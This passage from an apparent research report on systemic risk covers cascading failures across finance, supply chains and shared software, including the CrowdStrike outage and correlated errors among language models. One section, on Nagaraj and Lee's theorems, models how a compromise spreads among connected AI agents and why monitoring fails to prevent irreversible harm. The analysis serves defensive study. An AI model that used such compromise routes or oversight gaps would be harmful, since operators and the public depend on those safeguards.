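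In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals attack smaller institutions, one bank fails, and customers gradually move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign governments spy on banks for years while services continue normally. In the most severe, an attack on payment, clearing and settlement systems and a disinformation campaign together do lasting damage to the EU's financial sector. The ESRB attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, so modelers can use them to choose initial disturbances but not to estimate how often those disturbances occur.

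In a May 2026 post republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also warns that attacks could cause payment disruptions, cash shortages, forced sales and a loss of confidence. It adds that finance shares digital systems with energy and telecommunications, so one attack could affect all three. Slashdot's *IMF Warns New AI Models Risk 'Systemic' Shock To Finance* quotes the IMF's view that extreme losses could raise doubts about solvency.

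Later IMF work focuses on containing the damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) call for technical limits on how far a breach can spread and for strong recovery plans. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) asks regulators to find out where firms use AI and which trading strategies might move together. This information would also help modelers, because most of it had to be invented for the simulations above.

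Danielsson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of London School of Economics lecture slides, that a list of possible triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. He classes a trading outage or a runaway algorithm as non-systemic. The Knight Capital case supports this view, since the firm nearly collapsed but the market kept working. An attack that stopped settlement between all banks would be harder to class as non-systemic, because banks could not simply send their payments another way.

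Financial authorities also have powers that grid operators lack. Exchanges canceled about 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but grid operators can't undo a blackout. After the run on Silicon Valley Bank, US regulators closed the bank on a Friday and guaranteed all its deposits that Sunday. A model that omits such interventions will overstate how far many financial failures spread, much as a power-flow simulation that omits operators does.

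But those regulators had a weekend to decide. If AI agents move deposits within minutes, and payment systems run day and night, the authorities may have to act before they know whether a bank is insolvent or just offline. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that central banks might use AI to manage emergency lending faster than people can. In the earlier example, a bank facing a 20% discount became insolvent after losing $47 billion of deposits. At the speed of the Silicon Valley Bank run, that would take a little over a day, so staff could still approve a loan. If withdrawals were ten times as fast, staff would have less than three hours.

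## How disruptions spread through supply chains

A missing delivery usually takes days or weeks to stop a factory, because firms keep stocks of the parts they use. Whether the factory stops depends on how long the stock lasts, whether the factory can run without the part, and whether another supplier can provide it. Because these details differ from firm to firm, researchers often study supply chains with agent-based models, in which each simulated firm follows its own rules for ordering, producing and sharing out scarce goods.

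### One day in an agent-based model

Many of these models descend from *An Adaptive Regional Input-Output Model* (Hallegatte, 2008), which simulated Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina. It started from Leontief's table but limited how much each sector could produce, so disruptions could spread forward to customers as well as back to suppliers. *Assessing the Consequences of Natural Disasters on Production Networks* applied a similar approach to individual businesses and let them replace failed suppliers.

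Inoue and Todo (2019), in *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks*, built a much larger version with 1,109,549 real Japanese firms and about 5.1 million links between suppliers and customers. Each simulated day runs as follows:

1. Every firm orders its inputs.
2. Every firm adds up the orders from its customers and the demand from final consumers.
3. Every firm produces as much as it can, up to that demand. Its limit is either its own capacity or its scarcest input.
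4. A firm that can't meet all its demand rations its output among its customers.
5. Every firm adds deliveries to its stocks and subtracts what it used.

The ordering rule is

order = u + (n × u − S) / 6

Here u is the amount of the input the firm needs each day, n is the number of days of stock it wants to hold, and S is its current stock. The firm replaces what it uses and closes a sixth of any gap between its current stock and its target.

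The rationing rule first serves the customers whose orders have fallen furthest below normal. Suppose a supplier normally sells 100 units a day to each of two firms and another 100 to consumers. After a disaster, the firms order 60 and 70, consumers still want 100, and the supplier can make only 200. It gives 60 to each firm and 60 to consumers, then splits the remaining 20 equally between the second firm and consumers. Both firms get everything they ordered, while consumers get 30 units less than they want.

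Hallegatte's rationing rule gave every customer the same share of its normal purchases. Inoue and Todo rejected it because, under it, a 10% loss of capacity at 100 random firms could bring down the entire network, which they considered unrealistic. Their own rule is more plausible, but they did not derive it from records of how firms ration.

Simulated firms in the Japanese model can't find new suppliers, so they can only make up a shortage by buying the same product from other suppliers they already use.

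### How long a stock lasts

Suppose a factory uses 100 parts a day and keeps two weeks' stock, or 1,400 parts. If its supplier stops for one week, the stock falls to 700 and the factory keeps working. If the supplier stops for three weeks, the stock runs out after two and the factory closes for the third. A customer with a week's stock of the factory's products could get through that week without a delivery.

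After the one-week stoppage, the factory needs to refill its stock. Under the ordering rule, it would order about 217 parts (100 + 700/6) on the first day after the supplier restarts. But if the supplier can make only 100 a day, the stock stays at 700.

Inventories can't protect firms from every shortage. *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity* presents a later version of Hallegatte's model, which distinguishes three kinds of supplies: essential ones that firms can't store, such as electricity and water; essential ones that they can store; and ones they can do without for a while. A shortage of the first kind can paralyze the whole economy at once. *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories* describes the results for Katrina as "extremely sensitive" to several uncertain inputs.

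### Essential and replaceable inputs

Suppose a factory buys ten inputs of equal value and one of them stops arriving. If every input is essential, the factory closes once its stock of that input runs out. If every input is replaceable, it loses only 10% of its output. In practice, the loss depends on which input is missing. A tire factory can't run without rubber, but it can manage for some time without consultants.

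Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, tested how much this choice matters. They used value-added tax records to map sales among 91,595 Hungarian firms, then simulated the failure of each firm in turn. Their risk index for firm i is the share of the network's output that its failure affects:

risk index of i = Σ_j (s_j / Σ_l s_l) × (1 − h_j)

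Here s_j is firm j's normal sales to other firms, and h_j is the share of its output that remains after the failure has spread. The ranking begins with a group of firms that all have nearly the same, very high index:

| Rule for missing inputs | Firms in the top group | Output affected by each |
|---|---|---|
| Every input is essential to every firm. | 66 | About 42% |
| Every input is essential to physical producers, and none to other firms. | 47 | About 23% |
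| Only physical inputs are essential to physical producers, and none to other firms. | 32 | About 23% |
| No input is essential. | No such group | Much less |

Diem and colleagues consider the third rule the most realistic. About two thirds of the 32 firms on its list depend on one another so heavily that the failure of any one stops the rest. The others are mostly small firms that supply this core. The 32 firms therefore pose largely the same danger, a shutdown of the core, whichever firm fails first. A second source for a small supplier's product could remove that supplier from the list.

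The index describes a lasting failure. The model has no inventories, its steps have no fixed length in days, and no other firm takes over the failed firm's business. If an AI fault closed one of the 32 firms for a day, its customers' inventories might absorb the entire loss.

### Why sector averages hide critical firms

Only 165 of the Hungarian firms, or 0.18%, would each affect more than 1% of output if they failed, and firm size is a poor predictor of which ones. The largest firms in the top group are about 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

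Diem and colleagues simulated an 18% drop in the output of the electronic components sector in three ways. They spread the loss evenly over the sector's 69 firms, closed one firm, or cut another firm's output by 59%. A sector model would treat these as the same event, but the simulated damage to other sectors varied widely because 56% of pairs of firms in the sector had no type of supplier in common and 85% had no type of customer in common.

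A list of critical firms also goes out of date. Twelve of the 32 firms in the top group in 2016 had left it by 2017. The tax data also omit foreign suppliers, a serious gap for a small country that trades heavily. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler et al., 2023) argues for an international effort to collect such data, and cites an estimate that supply disruptions cost 2% of world output in 2021. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) found that the simulated spread of disruptions also depends on how finely a model distinguishes products, so even firm-level data may be too coarse.

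### A small shock in the Japanese model

In their main 2019 simulation, Inoue and Todo halved the capacity of 10,000 randomly chosen firms, about 0.5% of the country's total. Daily output had fallen 8% after 30 days and 48% after 200 days. The losses are this large partly because damaged firms never recover in this version, so the simulation is better evidence of how fast shortages could spread than of how much damage they would do.

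The same loss did more damage when it was concentrated in fewer firms. When 5,000 firms lost all their capacity, daily output eventually fell by 80%, because one missing input is enough to stop a firm. Output also fell considerably faster when every firm's product was unique, so that no supplier could replace another.

Inoue and Todo then simulated removing each of 7,332 firms, one at a time. Most removals had almost no effect, but 9.7% of them each cut Japan's output over a year by more than 10%. That share is hard to believe, because thousands of Japanese firms go bankrupt in an ordinary year, and if nearly a tenth of those bankruptcies did that much harm, national crises would be constant. The simulation doesn't let customers find other suppliers, as real customers do.

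### What happened after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami in Japan on March 11, 2011 gave researchers a rare chance to measure how far a disruption spreads. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, but their firms had customers and suppliers all over Japan. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) tracked the sales of 750,237 firms, 20,861 of them in the disaster area, and compared firms close to the disaster area in the supply network with firms farther away.

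| Firm's position in the supply chain | Change in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customer of a firm in the disaster area | −3.8 |
| Customer of such a customer | −2.8 |
| Supplier to a firm in the disaster area | −3.1 |
| Supplier to such a supplier | −2.1 |

The effect reached beyond direct trading partners, though it weakened with distance. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster cut Japan's growth in gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.47 percentage points over the following year, compared with 0.21 if the disaster area had had no supply links with the rest of the country. Supply links therefore accounted for a little over half of the damage. They also found that firms with partners in the affected area tended to adapt by forming new trading relationships.

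Inoue and Todo (2018), in *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes*, added recovery to the agent-based model and adjusted it until it matched Japan's monthly industrial production. In the best fit, firms held an average of nine days' stock, damaged firms halted production for six days, and repairs removed up to 2.5% of the remaining damage each day. The simulated loss over a year was 11.4 trillion yen, a little over 2% of GDP and roughly five times the estimate by Carvalho and colleagues.

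The choice of data probably explains part of the gap. Industrial production covers only mining and manufacturing, which depend on parts more than most services do, and Inoue and Todo acknowledge that using it may overstate the loss. Their model also leaves out the electricity shortages that followed the disaster, so some of the lost output attributed to missing parts may have come from power cuts. The close fit is weak evidence that the model can predict a new event, because Inoue and Todo chose the best of 8,400 combinations of settings after seeing the data.

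They then used the fitted model to simulate a predicted earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast. The direct damage was 12 times as great as in 2011, but the total loss was only 4.5 times as great, because a factory that has already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more when a second part is missing. For the same reason, adding up separate estimates for several AI failures could overstate their combined harm, although it understated the harm for the bank with two data providers.

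### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack led the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computer systems. Its British factories, which normally made about 1,000 vehicles a day, stopped for five weeks from September 1. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that a loose group of criminals first claimed responsibility, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers. According to InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, the attackers waited until just before a major launch of new models.

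The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a nonprofit that rates the severity of British cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It counted more than 5,000 affected organizations, including dealerships and several tiers of suppliers. Its chief executive, Will Mayes, told Computer Weekly that the damage spread through the business of one manufacturer, rather than through shared software as people usually expect.

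The £1.9 billion is a modeled estimate, not a sum of reported losses. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* gives some of the inputs. JLR lost about £108 million in fixed costs and profit per week of the halt, or £540 million in total, and needed another £50 million to £150 million to rebuild its systems. The center added losses at suppliers, dealerships and local businesses, and left out any ransom or data breach. It assumed production would not fully recover until January 2026, based on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown.

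Two other figures show how uncertain the total is. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points, or roughly £400 million, off that month's GDP. But this covers only one month and one industry, and restructuring at commercial vehicle plants caused some of the fall. InternetUA puts JLR's own loss at about $350 million (£260 million), while the monitoring center expected JLR to bear over half of the total, which would be at least £950 million. These two estimates of JLR's loss may count different costs. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, praises the center's speed but notes that it still had to check its first estimates against later data.

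JLR could also reduce the final cost by using overtime to make up some of the lost production. Issa and colleagues (2025) note that this has worked well after other disasters.

JLR's suppliers had lost a customer, so they needed cash rather than a stock of parts. A supplier with £2 million in the bank, costs of £500,000 a week and no other customer could survive a halt of four weeks but not five. Some suppliers took out loans, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, which the German broadcaster DW describes as mainly for the suppliers' benefit. Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on September 25, lists invoicing among the first systems the company brought back, so that it could clear its backlog of payments to suppliers. The Japanese model does not include firms' cash, so it would miss suppliers that failed for lack of money.

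### What AI ordering agents could change

AI agents could shorten shortages by finding new suppliers faster. In the earlier example, a three-week stoppage closes the factory for a week. If the staff take 18 days to find a replacement and receive the first delivery, it closes for only four days. If an AI agent cuts the 18 days to 13, the factory never closes.

But a faster search doesn't create spare capacity. After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas, a major maker of microcomputers for cars, took three months to recover, and undamaged assembly plants had to stop because they couldn't get its parts. An agent could have helped only if another company had suitable parts to sell.

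Buyers could also all choose the same replacement supplier. Suppose a failed supplier leaves 50 factories each short of 100 parts a day, and ten other suppliers can each make 500 extra parts a day. If the factories spread their orders evenly, they all get what they need. If all their AI agents rank the same supplier first, only 500 of the 5,000 parts needed each day arrive until the agents try other suppliers. Agents that use the same model and data are more likely to make the same choice.

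Restocking too quickly can also cause trouble. After a one-week stoppage, the factory in the earlier example ordered 217 parts because it was closing the gap in its stock gradually. An agent that tried to close the gap in one day would order 800. If every customer did this, the supplier would receive eight times its normal orders, even though nobody was using more parts.

Researchers study swings in supply chain orders with the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. Because orders and deliveries take time, a small change in what customers buy can grow into large swings at the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect. One cause is that players forget about goods already on the way. A player who is 20 units short and orders 20 a day until the first delivery arrives three days later will receive 60 units.

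*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models also made this mistake. The models' orders varied widely when researchers repeated the same game. However, AI agents that negotiated with each other could reduce the bullwhip effect.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) tested three language models in a simulated supply chain, with and without a fire at the supplier. All three models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. But in five of the six combinations of model and condition, the chain as a whole scored worse than under simple scripted rules, such as ordering up to a fixed stock level.

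Two of the models, DeepSeek and Luna, ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed large orders. In one typical run, a retailer's orders averaged 10.5 units a round but ranged from 0 to 24, so its supplier needed either spare capacity or a large stock. The game had no fixed cost per order, which would have been a reason to place large, infrequent orders. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger models may order more smoothly.

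If an AI ordering agent fails for a few hours, a two-week stock of parts makes the failure almost harmless, but the same stock can hide a failure that continues. Suppose the agent silently stops ordering a part that takes five days to arrive. With 14 days of stock and five days' worth of deliveries already on the way, the factory runs normally for 19 days. Staff have to notice the missing orders within 14 days, while production still looks normal, because an order placed later will arrive after the factory has stopped.

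## Simultaneous failures from shared AI models and software

Dependency models follow failures from one operator to the next, so they can miss a common-cause failure. If one faulty update stops two hospitals and an airline, a map of who depends on whom may show no link between them.

Adding the software company to the map as a supplier doesn't fully solve this, because most dependency models represent the harm a supplier does as a loss of service. If a security company shut down for a day, its customers' computers would keep running with slightly outdated protection, but a bad file from that company could crash them. A modeler therefore has to record what each supplier can change on its customers' machines, as well as what it provides.

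### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often backups fail together. It starts with Q, the probability that one unit fails in a given period. A share β of those failures comes from causes that hit every unit at once, and the rest are independent. For two units:

probability that both fail ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1. Shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability of a double failure, and coincidence contributes 0.009², or 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. If all failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01², or 0.0001, so shared causes make a double failure about 11 times as likely.

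Adding a third unit hardly helps, because the probability that all three fail is still about 0.001, roughly 1,000 times the one in a million expected if the units failed independently. The probability can't fall below βQ, however many units the operator adds.

Engineers can estimate β from failure records. If 100 of 1,000 recorded unit failures had shared causes, β is 0.1. This is much harder for AI agents because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, an operator may have seen all its agents fail together only once or never.

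### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

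CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains why so many computers received the file at once. The company released new versions of its program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not stage the smaller files that told the program what behavior to look for. A bug in the checking software let the bad file through, and CrowdStrike was also more confident because four earlier files of the same type had worked. Rogers had made a similar mistake when it lowered the risk rating of its network upgrade after the early phases succeeded. CrowdStrike's program contains AI models, but they arrive in the staged releases and did not cause the crash.

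The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024):

| Sector | Share of companies hit | Estimated direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 100% (all six) | $860 million |
| Health care | About 75% | $1,938 million |
| Banking | About 75% | $1,149 million |
| Manufacturing | About 5% | $36 million |
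| All sectors, excluding Microsoft | 25% | $5.4 billion |

The 5% for manufacturing follows from the total loss and an average of $6 million per affected company.

The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix's financial model, which draws on its monitoring of online services. It covers lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix's full report, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), says the true total is probably higher because the model leaves out knock-on losses at other companies.

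Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*. That is 58% of the estimate for all six airlines and would leave an average of $72 million for each of the other five. The two figures are compatible only if Delta lost far more than its competitors. Parametrix estimates the insured part of the loss at $540 million to $1.08 billion, while the risk-modeling company CyberCube estimates it at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

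Staff had to repair the crashed computers one by one, because withdrawing the file did not fix them. CrowdStrike's chief executive said on July 25 that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. By July 29 the figure was about 99%, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

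Many services returned sooner than that. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet connections of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759 of them (34%). Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 58% recovered within six hours and 8% were out for more than 48 hours. The disrupted services included 239 with a direct role in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Tully and colleagues measured the hospitals from outside, so they could not see whether staff had found ways to keep working.

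A model that disabled 1% of the world's computers at random would badly underestimate the CrowdStrike outage, because large companies used CrowdStrike disproportionately. It had about 15% of the security software market in 2023, according to Gartner figures in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but Parametrix says more than half of the Fortune 500 used it. The beta-factor model would overestimate the outage if it treated every customer as a unit, since only about a quarter of the Fortune 500 had disruptions. A shared cause often affects only units that have a particular setup and are switched on at the time.

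### Why some sectors escaped

Mac and Linux computers did not crash, and neither did Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes. Parametrix says software companies suffered relatively little because they mostly run Linux on their cloud servers. Of more than 6,000 such companies that it monitors, 700 reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal day and over 1,000 in some earlier outages. If the big cloud providers had failed too, the disruption would have spread to many companies that did not use CrowdStrike.

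The power grid kept working. Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart (2024), in *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project*, report that no electric utility had a physical impact and few had an IT impact. Grid operators in Texas, California and New England gave Public Power Current similar accounts, although some of the New England operator's internal systems failed.

The critical machines probably escaped the CrowdStrike failure because they ran other software or had no direct connection to CrowdStrike, but the published accounts do not settle this. A commentator at Energy Central credits NERC's rules, which require utilities to test updates before installing them, and adds that control centers have full backups. Neither explanation is complete. CrowdStrike promised only after the failure to let customers choose when to receive this kind of file, so a utility could not simply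 have held it back for testing. A backup control center that ran the same software would have received the same file.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

CrowdStrike's customers all depended on one company, but AI models that operators buy from different developers could also fail together, because tests show that their errors overlap a great deal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models also tended to share errors across companies.

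Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. One of the three models was GPT-4o, an older model.

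These correlations can be turned into a probability of failing together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ:

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With error rates of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1, the probability that both systems err together is 0.00109, almost the same as in the beta-factor model. For rare failures, ρ therefore gives nearly the same joint probability as an equal β.

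The formula also shows why a higher correlation need not mean more shared errors. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong 8.8% of the time. If better models are each wrong only 5% of the time, they are both wrong 3.1% of the time, even if the correlation doubles to 0.6.

Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often a larger group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also be faults in the test, since a wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail. Chen had already regraded all the answers once because an earlier grading program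 mis-scored some models.

None of these studies measured failures in working infrastructure. In the tests, every model answered the same questions, whereas two power companies usually face different conditions. Their AI systems would be most likely to make the same mistake during an event that affects both, such as a heat wave or a false news report. The tests also did not measure outages. Two models that make very different errors can still stop working at the same time if they run in the same data center.

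### Many agents built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, study large groups of AI agents built on the same foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath an AI product). Their 2026 monograph distinguishes harm that affects all the agents at once from harm that spreads from one agent to another.

For the first kind, they measure the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of periods. Suppose a shared fault occurs in 3% of periods and does one unit of harm to every agent, while unrelated mistakes add an average of 0.15 units per agent. The average harm over all periods is 0.18 (0.03 + 0.15). The shared fault occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so the average harm in those periods is 0.75 (0.6 + 0.15). Adding agents evens out the unrelated mistakes but not the shared fault, so it cannot bring this average below 0.75.

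For the second kind, the outcome depends on the propagation factor, which here is the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that a compromise passes along each one. Below 1, an outbreak stays small. Above 1, it can reach a share S of the group, where

S = 1 − e^(−propagation factor × S)

If each agent has four connections and an attack has a 0.5 chance of spreading across each one, a compromised agent compromises two others on average, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups limits an outbreak from one starting point to about 20% of all agents, but an attacker who can start in all four groups still reaches about 80%. Using different models can also help, because an attack written for one may not work on another. If that cuts the chance of spread from 0.5 to 0.2, the average falls to 0.8 and large outbreaks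 stop.

Isolating the groups does not lower the floor, because a faulty model update reaches each group directly from the developer. CrowdStrike's file also reached computers directly from the company, without spreading from one computer to another. To lower the floor, operators have to reduce the share of agents exposed to the common fault or remove the agents' ability to take the harmful action. Releasing updates in stages reduces the exposed share temporarily.

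Nagaraj and Lee prove a stricter version for irreversible harm. In their example, the fault makes half of the exposed agents take an irreversible harmful action, compared with 1% normally, and the floor is 0.304. Halving the exposed share lowers the floor to 0.157. Better monitoring doesn't change it, because the theorem assumes that monitoring acts only after the harm is done. Detection helps when failures are reversible. For example, CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file spared every computer that came online afterward.

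Another theorem shows that agents can fail together even when no two share a model, if they copy one another more under stress. Nobody has tested whether real agents copy more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which AI agents followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals, but the experiment did not put the agents under stress.

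| Theorem | Main assumption | Result with assumed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fault creates a floor. | The fault hits the whole group at once, and other harm is independent. | 0.75, against an average of 0.18 |
| Large outbreaks need a propagation factor above 1. | The group is very large and its connections are random. | 80% of agents reached at a factor of 2 |
| Monitoring can't lower the floor for irreversible harm. | Monitoring acts only after the harm. | 0.304, with or without monitoring |
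| Different models can still fail together. | Agents copy one another more under stress. | 0.29, against an average of 0.17 |

The theorems hold when their assumptions are true. The simulations in the monograph make the same assumptions and use invented inputs, so their close match with the formulas confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating the inputs from real systems is still an unsolved problem.

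### What variety costs

A model chosen because it is different may also perform worse. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using probes that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

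By the formula, lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of using a checker from another model family. Suppose an operator's model is wrong 10% of the time and a second model checks it. If the checker is from the same family, is also wrong 10% of the time, and has an error correlation of 0.36 with the first model, both are wrong in 4.2% of cases. With a checker from another family and a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong in 3.3% of cases if the checker is equally accurate, but 4.3% if it is wrong 15% of the time. The operator should therefore measure how often both models are wrong instead of assuming that a different family is safer.

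More suppliers also mean more companies to secure. Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance per year of a failure that stops all its customers. If four banks share one supplier, there is a 2% chance that all four stop. If each has its own, the chance that all four stop is almost zero, but the chance that at least one stops rises to 7.8%. Separate suppliers are therefore better if customers can use another bank, but worse for a service that needs all four companies to work, such as a delivery that passes through four firms in turn, because it would stop almost four times as often.

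The case for variety is strongest when the second model is a backup for outages, because it then only has to be available when the first is not, and it matters less that both make similar mistakes. The case is also strong where one supplier dominates, as in Leytes's simulation of a compromised AI vendor. Staged releases can limit the damage from a bad update without adding a supplier, but they leave some customers waiting for security fixes. That delay is risky when attackers are quick, which is one reason for the hurried patching suspected in the November 2026 outages.

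### Ranking AI systems by importance and ease of replacement

An operator can't afford a backup for every AI tool. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a way for financial firms to decide which tools need one. A firm lists the AI systems behind each important service, then assesses how much damage losing each system would do and what could replace it. A system is "substitutable" if another model or provider could do the work, "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form without AI, and "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative.

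| Tier | Importance | Alternative | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, plan for the loss and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Another model, or a reduced service | Rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | None | Check that the system does not become more important |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Apply ordinary monitoring |

A customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 if the firm still has enough call-center staff to replace it, while an AI system that screens payments belongs in Tier 1 if the firm has scrapped the older rules-based system. Shelby argues that a written fallback plan doesn't count without trained staff, so a firm that cuts its call center may move the assistant into Tier 1 without noticing.

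The firm also has to know when to switch. A model that has become less accurate still produces outputs on time, so a monitor that only checks whether the model is running won't detect the problem. Shelby recommends testing outputs against known answers and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure.

The tiers are judgments rather than measurements, and Shelby acknowledges that one firm can't see how many others rely on the same provider. This limit matters most for systems that look easy to replace. Suppose two AI providers each serve half of a country's banks, and each can handle 20% more than its normal load. Every bank lists the other provider as its fallback. If one provider fails, demand on the other doubles, and it can answer only 60% of the requests, or fewer if the banks' software keeps retrying. Each bank's plan would work if that bank were the only one to switch. A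 regulator could find the problem by adding up the load the banks plan to move to each provider and comparing it with that provider's spare capacity.

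## What outage records show about spread between sectors

Outage records can show how often a failure in one sector spreads to others, and how far. The largest collection, drawn from news reports, suggests that failures often spread but usually stop after a few steps. Two well-documented disasters, in Spain and Portugal in 2025 and in Texas in 2021, show how much harm a short cascade can do.

### Thousands of incidents from the news

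TNO, a Dutch research organization, keeps a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world, compiled from news reports. In *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009) analyzed 1,749 European failures from the database and found that 501 (29%) resulted from another failure. Some of those 501 were caused by failures in the same sector, so the share that spread between sectors was lower.

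*Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) repeated the analysis in June 2009, when the database had grown to more than 4,500 events. Both studies found that fewer sectors start cascades than many dependency models suggest, and both found hardly any reports of interdependencies.

In a third paper, *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, the same group (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) reports that cascades are not rare, but that they follow a small number of one-way paths starting in energy or telecommunications, and that most stopped quickly. Stergiopoulos and colleagues, summarizing these statistics, add that a failure rarely reaches a system four or five links away.

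A simple calculation gives a similar result. Dividing knock-on failures by all failures, as Ren and Dobson did for power lines, gives a propagation factor of 501/1,749, or 0.29. If that factor stayed constant, one initial failure would cause an average of 0.007 failures at the fourth step (0.29⁴).

These findings suggest that a typical cascade disrupts several sectors at once rather than passing from one to the next, because energy and telecommunications directly supply so many other sectors. A blackout stops trains, traffic lights and card terminals at the same moment because each depends directly on the grid.

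Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure, but the data don't support a conclusion that strong. The case for oversight rests largely on rare disasters, and an average over thousands of mostly smaller incidents is weak evidence about those. Some cascades may also have stopped quickly because regulators had already required backup power.

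### What the news leaves out

Journalists report failures that people notice. If a hospital's generator starts on time during a power outage, they usually don't write about it, and operators seldom publish their near misses. A database built from news reports therefore overstates the chance that a failure will spread.

A simulation shows how large this bias could be. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* (Hoff, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) describes 120,000 simulated failures in artificial power and water networks for Phoenix, each starting with outages on transmission lines. In 89% of the runs, no substation or water system lost service. About 3.7% ended in a large cascade across both networks. Local newspapers would probably cover only the 11% of cases in which something beyond the lines failed. An analyst who relied on them would estimate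 the risk of a large cascade at about one in three (3.7/11), when it was about one in 27.

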